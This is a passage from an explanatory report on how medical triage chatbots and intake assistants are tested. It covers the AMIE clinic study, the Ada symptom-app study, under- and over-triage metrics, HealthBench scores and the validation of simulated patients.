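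Fraile Navarro and colleagues prefer to compare the other models' 16.7% with 25% for ChatGPT Health, which under-triaged one of the four vignettes in the version they used. This comparison matches the wording exactly but relies on only four ChatGPT Health responses. In the symptoms-only asthma case, that version happened to be the only one of the 16 in which ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department. All 64 responses are a better guide to how it handled these vignettes.

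### Whether "go if" is safe advice

Of the 720 free-text answers to the patient-language vignettes, 60% made a recommendation for more urgent care conditional on information the model did not have, such as a glucose reading or whether a symptom returned. About 37% included at least one question for the patient. These percentages are approximate because the researchers counted the answers by searching for typical phrases.

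There is a good case for conditional advice when the patient can easily find the missing information. Someone with type 1 diabetes often has a meter at home and can take a reading in minutes. Those who need hospital care can then go, and the others can avoid a needless trip. The typical ketoacidosis answer also included instructions for patients who couldn't check, so a patient with no meter who followed them would go to the emergency department.

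But a conditional answer gives the patient more steps to get wrong. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 people with diabetes send the message about thirst and nausea, and 30 of them have ketoacidosis. If the assistant tells everyone to go to the emergency department and 80% go, 24 of the 30 get there, along with 56 people who didn't need to. If it instead tells them to check their ketones first, and 90% check, 90% of those read the result correctly and 80% of those with a high result go, then about 19 of the 30 get there and hardly anyone goes needlessly. Conditional advice will miss more emergencies whenever fewer of the patients who need emergency care complete all the steps than would follow a direct instruction.

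Some patients also ignore direct instructions to go to hospital. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, cites a study in which 53% of the patients whom an AI tool had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours, though some may have found care elsewhere or recovered.

The larger danger is that the patient acts on the first sentence and never comes back. Paruchuri and colleagues found that many health conversations with chatbots end after a single exchange. "Get seen today" is also hard to follow late in the evening, when the clinic is closed and a patient may decide that tomorrow is close enough. Medical Economics reports that about seven in ten of ChatGPT's health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. Scoring only the main recommendation is therefore partly justified, because it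 may be the only part the patient follows.

The list of conditions can also be incomplete. *Large language models for late-life depression* checked whether chatbots gave full safety-netting, which means telling patients which changes mean they should seek more urgent help. ChatGPT gave it in full in 73% of the relevant answers, Gemini in 63% and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 50%.

The order of the advice may matter as much as the conditions in it. A patient who is told "See a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" but skips the check will wait for an appointment. The same patient would go to hospital if the advice were "Go to the emergency department now, unless you can check your ketones straight away and they are normal." The second wording would also send more people there needlessly, so it makes sense only where a delay could do serious harm, as with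 ketoacidosis. Neither study tested how patients respond to the two wordings.

For the 58-year-old with the aching jaw, the equivalent would be to recommend emergency care unless the pain had clearly started without exertion, sweating or breathlessness. That seems too cautious if the patient mentions only an ache, but sensible once they mention the stairs.

### Later tests and the missing one

Other tests also show that the 51.6% error rate does not apply to medical AI in general, or even to all tests that demand a letter. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric vignettes and a similar four-level scale. When the chatbots had to choose a letter, they under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies. When they wrote a one-sentence recommendation, they identified 96.2% of emergencies, so the format made little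 difference in this study.

Caution explains some of that success, as 763 of the 786 wrong letter answers were too urgent. In the few missed emergencies, as in the asthma failures, the chatbots often recognised that the patient was deteriorating but treated the absence of a classic warning sign, such as active suicidal intent, as reassuring.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also describe a test of OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, on the same benchmark as ChatGPT Health. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies overall. The rate was 25% with symptoms only and 0% with measurements, whereas ChatGPT Health did slightly worse with measurements than without them. The original vignettes and restrictions therefore don't cause every system to fail half the time.

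Newer models still underestimate the urgency of some serious breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged high-risk respiratory cases in four of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in eleven. These cases differ from the original asthma vignettes, so the results can't show whether the newer ChatGPT would handle those vignettes better.

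Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, because it was unavailable in Australia. They tested the other models through an API, without the instructions and safety features that OpenAI adds to its product. Their study therefore cannot show how ChatGPT Health would have answered in free text, and it provides no evidence about the missing crisis banners, which are a product feature.

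Mount Sinai says its team plans to test later versions, but there appears to be no published retest of ChatGPT Health on these emergencies. Neither side has tested OpenAI's main argument, that follow-up questions would have changed the result. Even the free-text experiments stopped after the first reply, so a model that asked about the patient's glucose or breathing got no answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a test with scripted replies to such questions, and describe it as the most important experiment missing from this field, including from their own work.

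## A system that asks first, with real patients: the AMIE clinic study

Neither side in the ChatGPT Health dispute tested what happens when a patient answers the chatbot's questions. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) did so at a Boston clinic, where 100 patients with real complaints chatted with Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) before they saw a doctor. Physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, so the study provides evidence about history-taking but little about triage.

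### How AMIE takes a history

AMIE runs on Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model family that newer versions have since replaced. The developers gave it no extra medical training. They shaped its behaviour through instructions, which they refined using clinicians' feedback and simulated patient conversations. During a chat, the system moves through five phases and updates four sets of notes: a summary of the patient, a working differential diagnosis, a list of information gaps and a draft management plan.

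| Phase | What AMIE does | Problem this can address |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Asks for basic details and the main complaint | Missing facts |
| History taking | Asks questions based on its working diagnoses and its list of gaps | Missing facts |
| Diagnostic validation | Asks questions that separate the remaining diagnoses, then reads its summary back for correction | Missing, misunderstood and wrong facts |
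| Assessment | Presents possible diagnoses and next steps to discuss with a doctor | None directly |
| Wrap-up | Answers the patient's questions and sometimes revises the assessment | Facts the patient mentions late |

AMIE's main defence against missing facts is its list of gaps. The list may help in the same way as the placeholders that marked deleted lines in Fu and colleagues' test, but AMIE has to identify the gaps itself. If its possible causes of jaw pain don't include a heart problem, the list may not include a question about exertion.

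AMIE also finishes its questions before it gives an assessment. This avoids the premature self-care advice that Hua and colleagues saw from general-purpose models, but it could delay a warning in an emergency.

The running summary helps with surplus information because the model has to choose what to keep. In the jaw-pain case, the summary should leave out the wedding and the toothpaste. Supervising physicians said in interviews that AMIE could steer unfocused accounts back to the important clinical details, which is some evidence that the approach works with real patients.

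The read-back mainly checks for misunderstandings, and could have caught the swapped height and weight in the back-pain pilot. It is less likely to catch a patient's own omissions, because someone who doesn't think the stairs matter won't notice that the summary leaves them out. Patients may also approve a summary too quickly after a long series of questions, much as people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment did with recommendations.

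Brodeur and colleagues did not compare AMIE with a version without the list of gaps or the read-back, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

### Who took part and who watched

The study ran from April to November 2025 at a large primary care practice belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Participants were adults registered there who had booked an urgent appointment about a single complaint. Triage staff had judged that they did not need emergency care. They also had to speak English as their main language, use the clinic's online portal, and own a laptop or desktop computer so that the supervisor could watch through a shared screen. The researchers excluded patients with a known pregnancy or a mental-health complaint.

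Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the appointment. One of seven physicians watched live on a video call, with camera and microphone off, and had instructions to interrupt in any of four situations:

- There was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The interaction with the AI was causing the patient significant distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
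- The patient asked to stop.

As soon as the chat ended, the supervisor spoke to the patient to address any concerns and correct AMIE's errors. The doctor who was due to see the patient then received the transcript, a summary and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. The researchers ran the first ten chats as a pilot and paused to review them before recruiting anyone else.

The preprint, released in March 2026, gives the number of patients as 100, which is how many completed the chat. Reports of the journal version give 98, which is how many were included in the analysis. Of the 114 people who started, seven dropped out because of technical problems or departures from the protocol, five because the system failed, and two because they turned out to meet the exclusion criteria. Two of the 100 who completed the chat then missed their appointments, one because she was outside Massachusetts and could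 not legally have the video visit, and the other because the symptoms had gone. Google announced the journal publication in Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (October 2026).

Of the two patients excluded late, one had a concern involving pregnancy and the other had one involving mental health. Both were booked for a different reason, so what they wanted to talk about hadn't been identified at the clinic's own intake and came out in the chat.

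### What the supervisors had to fix

No chat met the criteria for being stopped. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the researchers recorded one hallucination (a false statement by the model) and five cases that needed clinical clarification. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future* describes these five as cases where supervisors added missing clinical information.

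The preprint reports only three remarks by supervisors, perhaps because its definition was narrower. One came after AMIE told a patient that a past operation was still to come. With a second patient, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. With a third, the supervisor clarified when to seek emergency care.

Two of those three remarks concerned urgency, which matters most in triage. AMIE had presumably failed to ask or settle the question that the supervisor put to the second patient. A patient using AMIE alone would not have heard that question. If the hallucination and the clarifications came from six different chats, supervisors had to add or correct something in about 6% of the study's chats. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 13%.

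Physicians who later read the transcripts thought AMIE's histories were good. They gave unfavourable ratings for past medical history in two of the 98 cases, family history in four and medicines in one. The raters could tell if AMIE had skipped a topic, but not whether a patient had held back an important fact when AMIE did ask, because they saw only what the patient had typed.

### Diagnoses and plans

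Eight weeks after each appointment, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the patient's record and agreed on a final diagnosis.

| Where the final diagnosis appeared on AMIE's list | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 of 98 | 56% |
| In the top three | 73 of 98 | 75% |
| In the top seven | 88 of 98 | 90% |

These counts include diagnoses that were very close but not exact. They may also slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy, because AMIE could have influenced some of the diagnoses it was checked against. In 52 cases the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgment without a confirming test, and many of the treating doctors had read AMIE's list before deciding. Doctors reported reading the material in 44 visits, and in 25 of those they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Accuracy was still high in the 46 cases that a test confirmed, where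 this influence is less of a concern.

Panels of three physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the treating doctors. They found no significant difference in the quality of diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) describes the doctors' advantage as unsurprising, because AMIE could not examine the patient or see the medical record. The doctors could do both, and often had AMIE's transcript as well.

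To keep the raters from knowing which plan came from AMIE, the researchers put the plans into a common format and cut the lists of diagnoses to the same length. The raters still guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct. Brodeur and colleagues cite the 59% as a sign that the blinding worked, but 70% is well above chance, so some of the ratings may reflect the physicians' opinions of AI.

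The doctors mostly found the material useful. They returned surveys for only 60 visits, and had not had a chance to read the material before 16 of them. They said it helped them prepare for 33 of the other 44. In interviews, they said they could spend the appointment checking the history instead of collecting it. One doctor rated a chat as somewhat harmful. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that AMIE had listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possibility, and the doctor feared this had made the patient anxious. A longer list of diagnoses is more likely to include the right one, but it also shows the patient more wrong ones.

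### Confidence that rose either way

AMIE revises its differential diagnosis after every turn, so Brodeur and colleagues could follow its reasoning through each conversation. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the diagnoses and their probabilities at each turn and check them against the final diagnosis.

AMIE's confidence rose as the chats went on, whether or not they led to the right answer. Neither its confidence nor the entropy of its list of possible diagnoses was associated with accuracy. After the first turn, the list was already much more accurate in successful conversations than in unsuccessful ones, and further questions improved it only in the successful ones.

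The pattern Ling found with written cases also appears with real patients. It is a problem for any assistant that stops asking questions when its uncertainty falls far enough, because uncertainty fell by a similar amount in the conversations that went wrong. It also suggests that the first few working diagnoses matter a great deal, since they determine which gaps AMIE tries to fill. The analysis was exploratory, and only about ten conversations ended without the right diagnosis on the list, so it would be worth repeating in a larger study.

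### What zero stops in 98 conversations proves

Zero stops does not mean zero risk. Suppose every chat has the same probability *p* of needing a stop. The chance of seeing none in *n* chats is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is usually taken as the one that would produce no events only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

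The approximation is called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 98 chats, the upper limit is 3/98, or about 3%. (With all 100 completed chats it is almost the same.)

So the result rules out a system that needs stopping in one chat out of ten, but not one that needs stopping in one out of 35. If the rate were 3% among the 200,000 or more patients whom NHS England expects its triage tool to reach within a year, at least 6,000 conversations would need stopping, and no physician would be watching to stop them. Researchers would need about 3,000 chats without a stop to show that the rate is below one in 1,000.

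The 3% limit also applies only to the event the researchers counted, under the study's conditions. They did not count the case of the patient with the possible emergency as a stop. Supervisors knew they would speak to the patient as soon as the chat ended, so they could let a mistake pass and correct it a few minutes later. Patients knew that a physician was watching and that their doctor would receive the transcript, which may have made their accounts more useful, as the experiment by Reis and colleagues suggests.

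The study provides no upper limit on how often AMIE misses emergencies, because no participant needed emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to direct unstable patients to emergency care in the real world remains unstudied. Every participant also had an appointment before the chat began, so the disposition was already settled. The 58-year-old with the aching jaw would have been ineligible both for having a possible heart attack and for typing on a phone.

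Participants were also younger than the clinic's usual patients. About half were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of all urgent visits during the study. Supervisors noted that older patients often needed long chats because they typed slowly, took many medicines and had more complex histories. The study had relatively few of these patients, for whom a missing fact is most likely to matter.

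The Oxford trial found that patients often do badly when they chat with a general-purpose model without guidance, whereas AMIE obtained a good history from most of the clinic patients and passed it to someone who could use it. But Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and without a comparison group it can't show that patients were better off than they would have been with a form or a nurse. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam wrote in March 2026 that larger studies with controlled comparisons were forthcoming.

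### A symptom app and what its users did next

The AMIE study measured the conversation and the diagnosis. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) measured where people went for care after using Ada, the symptom app that improved people's triage decisions in Kopka and colleagues' German trial. CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network, had built Ada into its app.

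*Patients' Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment* (Miller, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Ada app uses a database of diseases and symptoms that doctors compiled from the medical literature. The app uses the database as a Bayesian network, which is a model of how likely each symptom is with each disease. Like MedClarify, Ada updates the probabilities after every answer and uses information theory to choose the next question, but its probabilities come from the database instead of a language model's estimates.

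Ada also limits what a patient can say. *Novel Methods in the Surveillance of Influenza-Like Illness in Germany* reports that users type a symptom and then pick the closest match from a list of medical terms. This keeps irrelevant details, such as a wedding or a seating plan, out of the calculation, but it also excludes any significant remark that has no matching term. According to *Patient's Perception of Digital Symptom Assessment Technologies in Rheumatology*, the final report lists symptoms as present, not present or unsure, which keeps "no" separate from "not known".

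Cotte and colleagues enrolled 1,470 adults between November 2023 and October 2024. Before the assessment and again after reading Ada's report, participants stated what care they planned to seek. The app then showed them services they could book. The researchers checked CUF's records for visits over the next 14 days and emailed anyone who had none. Immediately after the report, 33% of those who answered both questions had changed their plans, and the share who were unsure what to do had fallen from 12.6% to 5.0%.

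For 717 people, the researchers knew both the original plan and what the person did:

| Type of care | Planned before the assessment | Actually used |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Emergency care | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Unsure | 13.0% | None |

More people used emergency care than had planned to, although the paper's discussion mentions reduced emergency visits. If the concern is under-triage, this may be more encouraging than a reduction. Physicians rated 95 of the 132 emergency visits as appropriate, and 54 of those 95 were by people who had not originally intended to go.

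A panel of three physicians judged which type of care would have been best for people who did not go to an emergency department. The original plan matched the panel's choice in 29.8% of cases, and the care the person received matched it in 64.4%. When people had only read Ada's report, the share of appropriate plans had risen from 30.0% to 35.3%, in a slightly smaller group. Most of the improvement came later, after the app had offered bookable appointments and the illness had had time to develop.

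Cotte and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of Ada's advice from the convenience of the booking links. They point out that people with an appropriate plan after the report were more likely to end up with appropriate care, even after allowing for their original plan, which suggests that the report had some influence. The rating method may also have contributed to the result, because the physicians worked from records of the actual visit. They probably knew where the patient had gone, which may have made that choice look more reasonable.

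Of the 96 people who had planned to go to an emergency department, 37 chose a less urgent option. The physicians could assess 29 of these 37, and agreed that 27 had not needed emergency care. Of the other two, one had pneumonia and the other had a suspected broken wrist. Ada had correctly recommended emergency care to both, but they went elsewhere. Many participants in the Oxford trial also did not act on correct advice.

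The study has no control group, and some people would have changed their minds anyway as they got better or worse. Several of the researchers work for Ada or CUF, although a CUF statistician independent of Ada audited the analysis. Participants were told not to use the app in an emergency, which again removes many of the cases that would test triage most severely.

Of the 207 people who chose less urgent care than they had planned, five later needed observation in an emergency department. But CUF's records don't cover public hospitals, where a serious mistake would be most likely to show. Many CUF patients go to public hospitals for inpatient treatment because private admission requires a large deposit. The researchers never learned what 749 of the 1,470 participants did, and that group could easily include someone Ada wrongly reassured who was later taken to a public hospital by ambulance.

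## How to test an intake assistant before patients use it

The studies of AMIE and Ada were both designed to exclude emergencies, so neither could show how often the software misses one. A developer who needs that figure before release has to combine several kinds of test, because each leaves out something that another can measure. It makes sense to start with the tests that cannot hurt anyone.

No regulator appears to have published the sequence below as a standard. The last column names a published rule or guideline where one applies, and the rest is inferred from the experiments described so far.

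| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched versions of written cases | Whether a missing fact or added noise changes the advice | Whether a question would bring out the missing fact | Inferred from the masking and rewriting experiments |
| Conversations with scripted or simulated patients | Whether the assistant asks for the decisive facts and stops at the right time | How people describe symptoms, or what they do with the advice | Inferred from conversational benchmarks |
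| Trial with lay users | What care people choose after the chat | How people behave when they are ill | Inferred from the Oxford trial |
| Supervised use in a clinic | The quality of histories from real patients, and common failures | Rare failures, and what happens without a supervisor | Design inferred from the AMIE study; the DECIDE-AI guideline covers reporting |
| Monitoring and retesting | Rare harms, and changes after an update | Harm to people whose later care nobody can trace | EU and UK law require monitoring of regulated products; the retesting schedule is inferred |

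### Four versions of every case

The 58-year-old's four messages are a model for the first stage. Each case needs a complete version, one without the decisive fact, one with irrelevant details added, and one with both changes. In the 58-year-old's case, the right answer is an ambulance for both the complete version and the one with only irrelevant details added. The version without the decisive fact has no single right disposition, so the answer key has to accept an action instead, such as asking how the pain began or warning about effort and sweating.

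Test sets often don't allow for incomplete messages. The respiratory benchmark in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* excluded questions too incomplete to support a clinical judgment. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, used 300 real messages from a medical website. Their guidelines let annotators flag a message as lacking information but still required them to assign it one of four levels of care, so a model could not get credit for asking a question.

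Clinicians should check that no trace of the deleted fact remains in the edited case and that the padding hasn't changed the urgency.

The version with both changes shows whether the two problems make each other worse. Suppose an assistant takes the right action in 95% of complete cases, 93% of padded ones, 70% of those with a fact removed and 50% of those with both changes. The extra loss from the combination is:

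(70 − 50) − (95 − 93) = 18 percentage points

A developer who added noise only to complete cases would see a loss of two points and conclude that noise hardly matters. The two-point figure is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real loss for triage.

### Letting the assistant ask

In the second stage, the assistant can ask questions and receive answers. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) partly test this in *CARE-Bench*. They rebuilt 500 cases from medical dialogues and patient messages, and revealed each patient's account in up to three steps. At each step, the right action was either to ask for information or to recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care.

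Researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When the right action was to ask, only 19.0% of replies did so. The figure rose to 33.5% when the researchers told the models to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment straight away.

Part of this may come from the scoring, which reduces each reply to one main action. When a user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT-5.5 advised sitting down, listed reasons to call 911 and then asked several questions. Hua and colleagues fairly object that the questions came last, where a dizzy person may not reach them, but asking late is different from not asking. GPT-5.5 also sorted the replies into the four actions. In a check of 120 replies, one human reviewer agreed with 95% of its decisions and the other with 85%, so a developer should have people read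 a sample of the replies.

Scoring only the last step would have missed most of the cases in which the models made a mistake. With the instruction, the models were right 73.9% of the time at the last step, when they had the whole account, but they got every step right in only 34.9% of cases.

CARE-Bench supplies the next part of the patient's account whatever the model does, so it cannot show whether a good question would have drawn that information out. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) used simulated patients who respond to the model. It turned 1,387 exam cases into consultations and tested 15 models. Diagnostic accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower than when the models received the full record, and it usually stopped improving after 6 to 12 turns. A developer could therefore run each case with different question limits, for example 3, 6 and 12, to see how much less accurate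 the assistant is in shorter chats.

Some cases should open with a request that isn't about symptoms. The 58-year-old, for example, might just ask for the next free slot with a dentist. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that can also book appointments and request prescriptions. Triage was acceptable in 32% of conversations for the weakest models and 88% for the strongest, and assistants often acted on an administrative request without checking the patient's symptoms.

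### What to measure

The formulas below are for triage with two levels, emergency care and anything less. If there are more levels, testers can calculate the first two rates at each threshold, as CARE-Bench does for professional care and for urgent care.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Under-triage rate | Emergencies that received less urgent advice ÷ all emergencies |
| Over-triage rate | Non-emergencies that received emergency advice ÷ all non-emergencies |
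| Change due to noise | Share of cases whose disposition changes when only noise is added − share that changes when the same message is sent twice |
| Fact recovery | Decisive facts obtained before the advice ÷ decisive facts missing from the opening message |
| Sufficiency at the moment of answering | Answers given when no remaining fact could change the disposition ÷ all answers |
| Needless questions | Questions to which no answer could change the disposition ÷ all questions |
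| Deferral rate | Cases handed to a clinician ÷ all cases |

An under-triage rate depends on which cases are in the denominator. In the respiratory benchmark, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all questions but 8.0% of the high-risk ones. The denominator of the lower figure includes people who could safely stay at home, whom no assistant can under-triage.

Fact recovery depends on the patient as well as the assistant. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) recommends giving credit for an adequate request even if the patient can't answer it, and recording separately whether the assistant received the information. It also separates essential requests from merely useful ones, which a developer needs to do before counting needless questions. A question is needless only if no answer could have changed the advice, given what the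 assistant knew when it asked. A question about exertion can therefore be worth asking even if the patient answers no.

Suppose the 58-year-old leaves out both the stairs and the sweating. The assistant asks which tooth hurts, whether the patient grinds their teeth and what they were doing when the pain began. It learns about the stairs and recommends an ambulance. Two of its three questions were needless, and it recovered only one of the two decisive facts, or 50%. But it had enough information to give the right advice, because in this example either fact alone calls for an ambulance.

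*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) estimates how much accuracy a model loses by answering too soon. It compares the model's accuracy at the first turn on which it answers with its accuracy after it has seen all the evidence.

Testers should report how often the assistant defers to a clinician, with separate figures for emergencies and non-emergencies. An assistant that refers everyone to a clinician would show no missed emergencies in the results, but it would leave every triage decision to someone else. If a patient needs an ambulance, a deferral without a timeframe should count as a miss.

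### One thousand patients, two assistants

In an invented set of 1,000 patients, 50 have an emergency. Assistant A gives the right advice to 92% of all patients but misses 15 emergencies, while Assistant B gives the right advice to only 85% but misses two. For comparison, the table includes two useless tools, one that sends no one to hospital and one that sends everyone.

| | A | B | Never send | Always send |
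|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 85% | 95% | 5% |
| Emergencies missed | 15 | 2 | 50 | 0 |
| Needless emergency visits | 65 | 148 | 0 | 950 |
| Under-triage rate | 30% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| Over-triage rate | 6.8% | 15.6% | 0% | 100% |

The tool that never sends anyone to hospital has the best accuracy, which is reason enough not to choose an assistant by accuracy.

B catches 13 more emergencies than A and causes 83 more needless visits, or about 6.4 for each extra emergency it catches. B is better if missing an emergency does more harm than 6.4 needless visits. With the earlier penalties of 50 for a missed emergency and 1 for a needless visit, A's total loss is 815 and B's is 248.

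The models in CARE-Bench present a similar choice. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of the cases that needed it, but recommended professional care in 56.9% of cases where that was unnecessary or premature. For Gemini Pro, the figures were 37.3% and 14.6%. A health service can't choose between them without deciding how to weigh the two errors.

Fifty emergencies are also too few to measure B's safety well. Two misses in 50 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.5% to 14%. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 emergencies with no misses to show that the rate is below 1%. If 5% of patients have an emergency, finding that many would take 6,000 patients, so test designers have good reason to add extra emergencies.

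### A test set that is half emergencies

Adding emergencies to the test makes overall accuracy misleading in a different way. For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 vignettes about problems such as testicular torsion, a twisting that cuts off the testicle's blood supply. They sent each one three times to each of six chatbots, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The chatbots chose the right level of care in 89.1% of the 900 responses.

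Half of the vignettes were emergencies. As Cai and colleagues point out, a tool that sent every patient to the emergency department immediately would score 50% and miss no emergencies. It scores 5% on the 1,000 invented patients. It would score 8.7% on Zhou and Li's 300 real messages, because only 26 were emergencies, even though the researchers had searched for messages with emergency keywords.

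A less extreme tool also benefits. Let π be the share of emergencies, *U* the under-triage rate and *O* the over-triage rate. Then:

Accuracy = π × (1 − *U*) + (1 − π) × (1 − *O*)

An assistant that catches every emergency but needlessly sends 40% of the other patients to hospital is 80% accurate when half the cases are emergencies and 62% accurate when only 5% are.

The chatbots in the urology study were much better than that. ChatGPT, for example, recommended the emergency department in all 75 responses to emergencies and in only three of the 75 responses to other cases, so 96% of its emergency recommendations were right. But at the same rates, it would send 50 of the 1,000 patients to the emergency department correctly and 38 needlessly. Only 57% of its emergency recommendations would then be right, and this is the figure a hospital needs to plan staff levels.

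The remedy is to keep the extra emergencies, report the two error rates separately, and use the formula to estimate accuracy for the expected mix of patients. That estimate still assumes the cases within each group resemble real ones, so vignettes with classic symptoms will make any assistant look safer than it is.

Running each vignette three times was also worthwhile, because a single run would have made some unsafe cases look safe. Claude recommended less than emergency care in five of its 75 responses to emergencies (6.7%). Those five responses came from three of the 25 vignettes, so in 12% of the emergencies a patient could have received the wrong advice by chance.

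### HealthBench and its successors

Many developers report a score on HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, most of them synthetic, and physicians wrote the marking criteria for each. Context seeking, or asking for information the user left out, is one of its seven themes and accounts for 594 conversations, according to *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026).

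*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces HealthBench's grading instructions, which tell a language model to score only the last reply in the conversation. The model being tested can therefore earn points for asking about exertion, but no patient answers, so HealthBench doesn't test whether the model would have used the answer.

Scores have barely moved for more than a year. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released in September, with those OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and earlier models. All scores are out of 100 and adjusted for length.

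| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.7 | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (1,000 difficult conversations) | 34.7 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (criteria that several physicians validated) | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 46.2 | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, where differences between strong models mostly reflect noise in the test. It recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking progress, but that test is poorly suited to evaluating intake. It covers consultations, documentation and research for clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. *MDIA* (2026) reports that only 115 of its 525 examples contain more than one user message. A gain of 18 points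 since GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that a model will ask a patient for missing information.

OpenAI's totals also don't separate context seeking from the other themes. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports the themes separately for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, which scored 35.2% on context-seeking conversations and 62.0% on emergency referrals. Those scores count only accuracy and completeness, so they also don't show how often the tool pointed out missing information.

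A long reply has more chances to meet a HealthBench criterion, so a model could raise its score by listing every possible warning and question. OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered GPT-5.1's score from 64.2 to 50.9. This adjustment matters for intake because a frightened patient may take in only one question. A developer should look at the adjusted score and also read some replies.

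*Linking Knowledge to Care* turned part of HealthBench into a test of follow-up questions. It kept 1,498 conversations whose criteria involved seeking more clinical context, and rewrote those criteria to judge whether a model identifies missing information and asks for it. This is closer to intake, but the test still ends once the model asks its question. CARE-Bench, MedRoundsQA and PatientAgentBench each test something that HealthBench leaves out, but none covers the whole task.

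In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians compared model replies with replies that other physicians had written without a time limit. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often failed to seek needed context than older models or the physician writers did. But writing a single reply differs from telephone triage, where a nurse can ask the next question in a few seconds.

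### Checking simulated patients against people

Most of these conversational tests use a language model as the patient, but in the Oxford trial, results with simulated patients were a poor predictor of results with people. A developer should therefore check the simulator before trusting the scores.

The usual way to check simulated patients is to ask clinicians whether their conversations look realistic. Clinicians rated PatientAgentBench's conversations 4.78 out of 5 on average, and their few complaints included simulated patients who used clinical jargon. A clinician can judge whether a patient could plausibly have written a message. But the test depends on whether simulated patients as a group leave out a symptom such as sweating as often as real patients do, which no one can see from one transcript.

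A better check would be to have lay people and the simulator present the same cases to the same assistant, then compare how often people and simulated patients mention each decisive fact in the first message. If 45% of people but 90% of simulated patients mention that a headache came on suddenly, the simulator reveals that fact too often, and an assistant that never asks about onset will look safer than it is. The developer can make the same comparison for late disclosures, irrelevant remarks, unanswered questions and abandoned chats. The cases that people find hard should also be hard for the simulator.

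If the two groups differ, the developer can instruct the simulator to omit facts at the human rate. The developer then needs to test the adjusted simulator on new cases, because it will naturally match the cases used to adjust it. The final comparison needs to use real patients' messages, because lay people who read a scenario already have every fact in front of them. Hua and colleagues propose a similar step for CARE-Bench, using messages from consenting patients.

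Test results also depend on the mix of simulated patients. Just over half of those in PatientAgentBench are cooperative, and the rest are anxious, terse, stoic, skeptical or confused. In MedRoundsQA, accuracy differed by 7 to 8 points between simulated patients with the lowest and highest levels of education. The gap could reflect a real inequality or a language model's stereotype of people with little schooling, and only a comparison with real people can show which. Until then, a developer should report results for each type of patient instead of one average.

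### From volunteers to patients

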